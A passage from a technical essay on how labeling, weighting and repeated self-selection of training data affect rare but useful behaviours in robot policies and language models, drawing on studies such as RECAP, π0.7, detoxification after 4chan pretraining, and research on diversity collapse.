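4. Run the policy with the positive mark, record which attempts succeed, and add the new attempts to the data. An expert can take over during some attempts to correct the robot. Then retrain the value function and the policy.

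This advantage gives a retreat a higher score than a simple progress measure does. Suppose the robot is 500 steps from finishing when a sleeve slips, and 50 steps later it is 600 steps from finishing. The slip has an advantage of −50 − 600 + 500 = −150. The robot then spends 50 steps opening the gripper and backing off, which leaves 550 steps. The retreat has an advantage of −50 − 550 + 600 = 0, although the shirt looks no closer to being folded. This requires a value function that predicts fewer remaining steps after the retreat than before it.

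An advantage of zero may not be enough for a positive mark. According to an earlier version of the paper *π∗0.6* (2025), about 40% of the robot's own data gets a positive mark during fine-tuning, with N set to 50 steps, or one second. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where good demonstrations produced reliable but slow policies, the share was only about 10%. If the value function is accurate, advantages should average roughly zero, so an ordinary retreat could easily fall below the threshold in either case.

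RECAP makes an exception for human corrections and labels them all positive, whatever the value function predicts. A person showing the robot how to regrasp a sleeve therefore always counts as good. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators don't always act optimally and that taking over can disrupt an attempt. The rule is still a sensible way to preserve recovery behavior, because it doesn't depend on the part of the scorer most likely to be wrong, but it doesn't cover the robot's own recoveries.

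The training procedure also leaves out the mark 30% of the time, so the policy learns to act without one. The developer can then exaggerate the effect of the mark by choosing actions in proportion to

π(a | o) · [π(a | o, good) / π(a | o)]^γ

With γ = 1, this is ordinary conditioning. In the earlier example of the slipping sleeve, γ = 2 would lower the probability of a regrasp from 44% to 14%. High values of γ can make a robot's movements too aggressive, according to the 2025 version, which relies mainly on the threshold instead.

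### What RECAP achieved

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso. For each task, they started with a policy pretrained with marks and fine-tuned on good demonstrations. Adding data from the robot's own attempts and human corrections more than doubled successes per hour on espresso and on a varied set of laundry. It also roughly halved the failure rate. The final policies succeeded in about 90% of attempts or more on every task except the varied laundry.

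These gains come from the whole method, including the new data. To test conditioning more directly, the researchers trained policies for T-shirts and shorts on the same data with two other methods: exponential weighting by advantage and a version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Neither improved much on the starting policy. Exponential weighting gave a reasonable success rate, but its policy was much slower than RECAP's.

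This is good evidence for RECAP as a whole, but it doesn't show whether labeling beats weighting in general. The weighted policy started from a model pretrained without marks, while RECAP's policy had used marks since pretraining. The comparison also covers only one task, and the developers had set RECAP's threshold unusually high for that task to encourage speed. A lower temperature might have made the exponentially weighted policy faster, but it would also have reduced the effective sample size.

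Another experiment shows how thoroughly conditioning can remove a behavior. The researchers laid out a T-shirt so that the starting policy often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of RECAP with 600 attempts each, the policy folded it correctly 97% of the time. This is excellent when the behavior is a real mistake, but the same process could presumably remove a useful recovery if a scorer consistently marked it as negative.

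### Adding worse data with and without labels

In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) test more directly whether labels make low-quality data useful. They ranked human demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts by speed and fold quality. They then trained two models each on the top 30%, the top 50%, the top 80% and all of the data, one with quality labels and one without.

Adding worse demonstrations without labels could make the policy worse, but with labels the policy kept improving up to the full dataset, even as the average quality of the data fell. This supports the argument that filtering discards useful information along with bad behavior. But people had annotated the quality of these demonstrations, so the experiment shows how conditioning works with good labels and doesn't test how it handles a learned scorer's mistakes.

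The labels in π0.7 give more detail than a single good or bad mark. Each episode has a quality rating from 1 to 5 and a length, and people also marked the segments in which the robot made a mistake. When they run the model, the developers ask for a quality of 5, no mistakes, and a length that only the fastest 15% of episodes would beat.

A separate mistake label could help preserve recoveries. If a slip and the following regrasp are in different segments, an annotator can label only the slip as a mistake. The request for speed works against recovery, because regrasps are probably rarer in fast episodes. Ai and colleagues didn't report how each label affects recovery.

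They did test the value of variety. When they removed the 20% of their data with the most diverse tasks, the model did substantially worse on unfamiliar tasks, such as wiping headphones with a cloth. Removing a random 20% did much less harm. Labeling the remaining data can't make up for removing examples that nothing else in the dataset resembles.

### Toxic text that made detoxification easier

A developer can also keep bad data in pretraining without labeling it and suppress the bad behavior later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained 1-billion-parameter language models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, an online forum known for offensive posts. The 4chan share ranged from zero to 25%.

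The researchers expected a model trained on more toxic text to represent toxicity more distinctly from other concepts. A network has to store more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so a rare concept may share a direction with unrelated ones, and suppressing the rare concept then damages the others too. Consistent with this expectation, simple classifiers detected toxicity slightly more accurately from the internal signals of the model trained with 25% 4chan text.

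They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. In steering, the developer finds internal directions associated with toxicity and shifts the model's signals away from them as it writes. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table gives toxicity scores on two sets of prompts, from 0 to 100, with lower scores being better.

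| Method | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean data | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic at first than the model trained without it, but less toxic after every one of these treatments. Weak steering barely affected its ability to predict ordinary text. With steering, the benefit peaked at about 10% 4chan text and then shrank.

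Li and colleagues also compared their approach with two ways of adding toxicity labels to the pretraining text. These lowered the ToxiGen score to 22.0 and 19.0 but left the other score at 28.3 and 30.1. Weak steering of the model trained with 10% 4chan text did better on both. The researchers didn't combine labels with steering, though the combination might have worked better still.

The model with 10% 4chan text trained on about 11% more text, and the study had no model with the same amount of extra clean text. The extra text could explain some of the model's general improvement, but it hardly explains why DPO cut its toxicity so much further. The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. With strong steering, attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against this model and 46% against the clean one. With only 200 prompts, that difference could be due to chance.

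Similarly, a robot policy plausibly has to be trained on slips to represent them well enough to avoid them, but the experiments with 4chan text don't test this.

### Wrong marks and content better left out

Conditioning still depends on the scorer's accuracy. If the scorer marks a bad segment as good, the policy learns to imitate it, just as it would after filtering. But a good segment marked as bad can still teach shared skills, whereas filtering would have removed it. A two-valued mark also limits the harm from very large scoring errors. If the top 10% of clips get a good mark, the glitched clips from the earlier example make up only a tenth of the good data, whereas exponential weighting gave them nearly all the weight.

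A more basic objection is that the model still learns the bad behavior. Korbak and colleagues used another language model to search for prompts that brought out unwanted text. Conditioned models resisted the search much better than ordinary ones on toxicity and personal information, but it kept finding more effective prompts through all ten rounds. Maini and colleagues argue that unsafe information is difficult and perhaps impossible to remove once a model has learned it. If the weights are public, anyone can also bring out the bad behavior by setting the mark to "bad."

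Some content is better deleted than labeled. A person's phone number doesn't teach a model anything it needs, and a low-score label wouldn't make the number private. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual and other "not safe for work" content from a language model's pretraining text and scrubbing sensitive personal information.

Toxic language is a harder case because a model may need to recognize it to avoid it or to moderate a discussion. Most robot fumbles are better labeled than deleted. A policy can learn from them what a slipping sleeve looks like, and a request for a badly folded shirt does little harm. But if a recording shows the arm swinging toward a person, the developer should probably keep it only for training the scorer.

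## What happens when selection is repeated on a model's own outputs?

A model can also produce its own training data. A robot attempts a task many times, or a language model writes several answers to each question. A scorer selects the best results, the developer retrains the model on them, and the new model produces the next batch. (RECAP's repeated data collection is a relative of this loop, but it keeps the bad attempts and adds human corrections.)

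Weighting a fixed dataset changes the mix of behaviors once. When selection is repeated on a model's own outputs, each round starts from the mix the previous round produced, so the weights multiply.

### A share that halves every round

Suppose regrasps make up 10% of a policy's behavior, and the scorer gives them half the weight of everything else. The ratio of regrasps to the rest starts at 1 to 9 and halves every round, so after n rounds their share is

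1 / (1 + 9 · 2ⁿ)

After five rounds this is 1/289, or 0.35%. The table also shows what happens if the developer adds some of the original data to every round.

| Rounds | Selected outputs only | 10% original data | 50% original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.7% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| 5 | 0.35% | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 1.8% | 6.7% |

Original data work like a weight floor here. A floor on the current batch would help much less. With λ = 0.1, regrasps would still fall to 0.55% after five rounds, because each batch would contain fewer of them for the floor to protect.

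A behavior can also disappear sooner than the formula implies. After eight rounds without original data, a batch of 1,000 attempts would contain 0.4 regrasps on average. Once a batch has none, a model that fits that batch perfectly will never produce another regrasp.

### Where the loop ends

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens if selection and retraining repeat forever. Their example is image generators such as Midjourney, which offer a user four pictures and enlarge the one the user picks. Many of the picked pictures end up in public datasets and can become training data for later models.

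In each round of their model:

1. The generator produces K outputs.
2. A generalized Bradley-Terry rule picks one of them, choosing output i with probability exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j), where s is the score. The best output is the likeliest winner but doesn't always win.
3. The next generator trains on many such picks.

If the current model gives output x the probability p(x), the next one gives it p(x) · H(x), where

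H(x) = the average of K · exp(s(x)) / (exp(s(x)) + the sum of exp(s) over K − 1 other outputs)

H is K times the output's chance of winning, so it can't exceed K, and a small K makes selection weaker. If a fold beats a regrasp in two comparisons out of three and K is 2, one round lowers the regrasps from 10% to 7%. As K grows, the result approaches the 5.3% in the table, and H approaches exp(s) divided by its average, which is exponential weighting with temperature β = 1. Repeating this weighting t times multiplies the original probabilities by exp(t · s), the same as weighting once with β = 1/t, so ten rounds at β = 1 are equivalent to one round at β = 0.1.

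Ferbach and colleagues prove that each round raises the average of exp(s) by at least

((K − 1)/K) · (variance of exp(s)) / (maximum of exp(s))

If exp(s) is 2 for folds and 1 for regrasps in the example, its variance is 0.09. With K = 2, the guaranteed rise is 0.0225 and the actual rise is 0.03. The average cannot exceed the maximum, so the rises and the variance must both shrink toward zero. In the end, all outputs have the highest score that the original model could reach. If several kinds of output share that score, they keep their original proportions relative to each other.

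This narrowing can happen even when the scorer makes no mistakes, unlike the disappointing results of selecting once on noisy scores. Suppose a robot has two ways to fold a shirt, and the scorer correctly scores the second as slightly worse, at 2.9 instead of 3. With a large K, each round reduces the frequency of the second method relative to the first by about 10%. After 50 rounds, that relative frequency is about 0.7% of its starting value.

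### Adding original data

If selected outputs make up a fraction c of each round's training data and original data make up the rest, the update becomes

new p(x) = (1 − c) · p₀(x) + c · p(x) · H(x)

where p₀ is the original distribution. Every output keeps at least 1 − c of its original probability, however low its score. There is also an upper limit if c is less than 1/K. Since H is at most K, no output can become more than (1 − c)/(1 − cK) times as common as it was. With K = 4 and c = 10%, the limit is 1.5. The average of exp(s) still ends up higher than at the start, so the developer gets some of the benefit of selection without the collapse.

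Ferbach and colleagues tested repeated selection on a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each round, the generator made 50,000 pictures and the selection kept 2,500. When the score was a classifier's probability that a picture showed an airplane, the generator ended up making airplanes. In a second test, the score was the classifier's confidence in its own answer, whatever the class. This score wasn't meant to favor any class, but classifiers are more confident about some classes than others, and the classes' shares of the pictures became steadily more unequal. When original pictures made up two thirds of the data, the shares stayed about equal and the average score still rose.

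The theorem assumes a scorer that never changes, scores with an upper limit, and a model that fits the selected data exactly. Real models don't fit exactly, so they could lose behaviors faster or slower than the theorem predicts. A rare behavior can drop out of a finite batch early, while a network that generalizes might still regrasp after its data no longer contains any regrasps. I would trust the theorem to predict the direction of change but not its speed.

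Switching between scorers can help preserve the range of outputs. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) draw one of several scorers at random for each pick. They prove that if two scorers favor clearly different outputs, then under certain conditions the model settles on a mixture in which each kind of output has a share close to the share of picks made by the scorer that favors it. On CIFAR-10, with each scorer favoring a different class, the effective number of classes, calculated from entropy, is 1.0 with one scorer, 3.0 with two and 5.4 with five.

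The results were worse when the scorers had unequal influence. When one of two scorers made 30% of the picks, the effective number of classes was 1.04. A 30–70 mixture would have given 1.8, so the minority scorer's preference had practically disappeared. This method also does not protect behaviors that no scorer favors.

### Hard questions drop out

When a language model trains only on its own correct answers, hard questions make up a smaller share of the training data, as hard tasks do under any filter for success. In the formula from *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026), a question's pass rate acts as its weight, so a question the model gets right 80% of the time supplies eight times as much data as one it gets right 10% of the time.

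Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, ran five rounds of selection on the outputs of a model that answers math questions about pictures. The original questions were spread fairly evenly over five levels of difficulty, but in the selected data the easiest level made up 51.1% and the hardest was nearly absent. The share of questions the model always got right grew with every round. Some of that growth came from the model improving, but its answers to the hardest questions also became 56.5% shorter, and test scores leveled off or fell in later rounds.

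The scorer only checked whether the final answer was right, so bad scoring is an unlikely explanation. Guo and colleagues tried four remedies:

- keep at most four correct answers per question
- repeat correct answers until every question has the same number
- generate more answers to questions that the model often fails
- start the model partway through a correct solution

The reported average gain over the plain loop is 3.86 points. In one setting, with eight answers per question, the best remedy raised the final average from 41.0% to 42.8%.

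### Right answers that were already likely

A checker that marks answers only as right or wrong gives every right answer the same score, so by the theorem, right answers should keep their original proportions. In practice, reinforcement learning with such a checker tends to favor the right answers that the model was already more likely to give. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the training objective does not depend on how a model divides its probability among right answers, so it does not correct an imbalance.

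Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, trace the problem to two biases. One, selection bias, arises because training can reward only the answers the model happens to produce. In 16 attempts, a right answer with a probability of 30% will almost certainly appear, while one with a probability of 1% has a 15% chance of appearing. An answer that doesn't appear gets no reward and loses probability to those that do.

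Reinforcement bias means that more likely correct answers gain more probability. In the formal result, though, each correct answer's gain is proportional to its original probability, so the ratios between them don't change. For example, 30% might become 60% while 1% becomes 2%. Selection bias must therefore cause most of the narrowing among correct answers, at least in this simplified model.

Their remedy, differential smoothing, subtracts γ · log p(x) from the reward of a right answer, so unlikely right answers earn more. Putting this reward into the formula for exponential weighting makes the new probabilities of right answers proportional to

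p(x)^(1 − γ/β)

If γ is half of β, this takes the square root of the imbalance, so 100 to 1 becomes 10 to 1. For wrong answers, the method instead penalizes unlikely ones more, which is meant to improve accuracy.

On math benchmarks, differential smoothing raised success on a single attempt by 0.2% to 2.9% compared with ordinary training, and success within 64 attempts by 0.5% to 6.7%. In another comparison, the ordinarily trained model scored 9.5 points higher than the original model on a single attempt but 3.8 points lower when both had 8,192 attempts. The model trained with differential smoothing scored higher than the original in both cases, by 12.7 points on a single attempt and 1.6 points with 8,192.

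*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) notes that selection bias is present in every update, so it can't by itself explain when training stops expanding what a model can solve. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of eight would almost certainly solve it within 256, yet most updates go to problems with at least one success, even in the first pass through the data.

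### The same narrowing in images

With images, the scorer is usually a reward model trained on human preferences. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that variety would collapse even if this reward were perfect. At a low enough temperature, only the best image is left. A KL penalty is supposed to prevent this, but it is calculated from images the current model generates, so once the model stops producing some kind of image, the penalty no longer pushes it to produce that kind again.

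DRIFT, the proposed remedy, generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on a group with similar rewards, so that outliers don't dominate. It also adds random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt and gives each image a bonus for differing from the others made from the same prompt.

The table shows results for two versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with PickScore as the reward model. GRPO is a standard reinforcement learning method. The Vendi score measures the effective number of different images.

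| Model | Training | Reward | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.5 | None | 0.27 | 79.0 |
| Version 1.5 | GRPO | 0.59 | 36.9 |
| Version 1.5 | DRIFT | 0.92 | 44.9 |
| Version 3.5 | None | 0.17 | 72.7 |
| Version 3.5 | GRPO | 0.74 | 36.2 |
| Version 3.5 | DRIFT | 0.91 | 44.0 |

DRIFT improved on GRPO in both reward and variety, but by this measure it recovered less than a quarter of the lost variety. Across several measures, two reward models and all the competing training methods, the average gains ranged from 3.88% to 81.42% in variety and from 14.38% to 56.45% in reward. The 81.42% is a gain over a low baseline. On that measure, the competitors averaged about 0.10 and DRIFT scored 0.17, compared with 1 for the original model. DRIFT also requires extra computation, and Liu and colleagues intend it for tasks with many acceptable outputs.

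### When is lost variety a problem?

A model can lose variety without losing coverage of the behaviors it needs. A robot that always folds the left sleeve first loses little if starting with the right would work just as well, but it must still be able to regrasp.

More variety can even reduce success. Gai and colleagues tested a bonus for variety among all answers, right or wrong, on four tasks. The bonus lowered the rate of success within eight attempts by 9.0% on the task that averaged 1.5 right answers per problem, and raised it by 3.4% on the task that averaged 15.7. The other two tasks fit the same pattern, although four tasks is a small sample.

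Some equally good answers can also become worse than others when circumstances change. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a set of problems with many correct answers, such as coloring a graph or planning with a limited set of ingredients. After reinforcement learning, a 3-billion-parameter model's correct answers were less varied in 14 of 15 comparisons. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, was correct in all 1,024 attempts at the harder coloring problems, but 95.1% of pairs of answers to the same problem were the same coloring.

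The researchers then withdrew an option, such as a color or an ingredient, and checked whether any of four right answers from a model still worked. They compared ordinary training with a remedy called replay, which stores one example of each kind of right answer the model finds and trains on all of them equally. This is similar to using calibration to set the share of each behavior, with all shares equal. Replay raised the chance that at least one answer still worked by about 20 percentage points for graph coloring and 10 for ingredients, but hardly at all for algebra. Replay changes the model in other ways too, so the gain may not come entirely from variety. It also can't restore an answer the model never found.

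Losing variety may eventually hurt ordinary performance too. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, found that accuracy fell abruptly late in training, after models had narrowed to fewer ways of solving problems. They also prove that a fixed KL penalty can't prevent this narrowing if the best method's reward advantage is large enough relative to the penalty's weight, β. Prompting the model with several methods and balancing their progress raised scores by up to 13.4 points. But d'Aliberti and colleagues saw accuracy hold steady or improve as variety fell, so a model can narrow for some time without losing accuracy.

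A robot that trains on its own successful attempts could lose the ability to regrasp in the same way, without anyone noticing. As the policy gets better at gripping, it drops fewer sleeves, so each batch contains fewer regrasps even if the scorer rates them highly. To guard against this, the developer could include the original recordings of regrasps in every training round and repeat the recovery tests described earlier.
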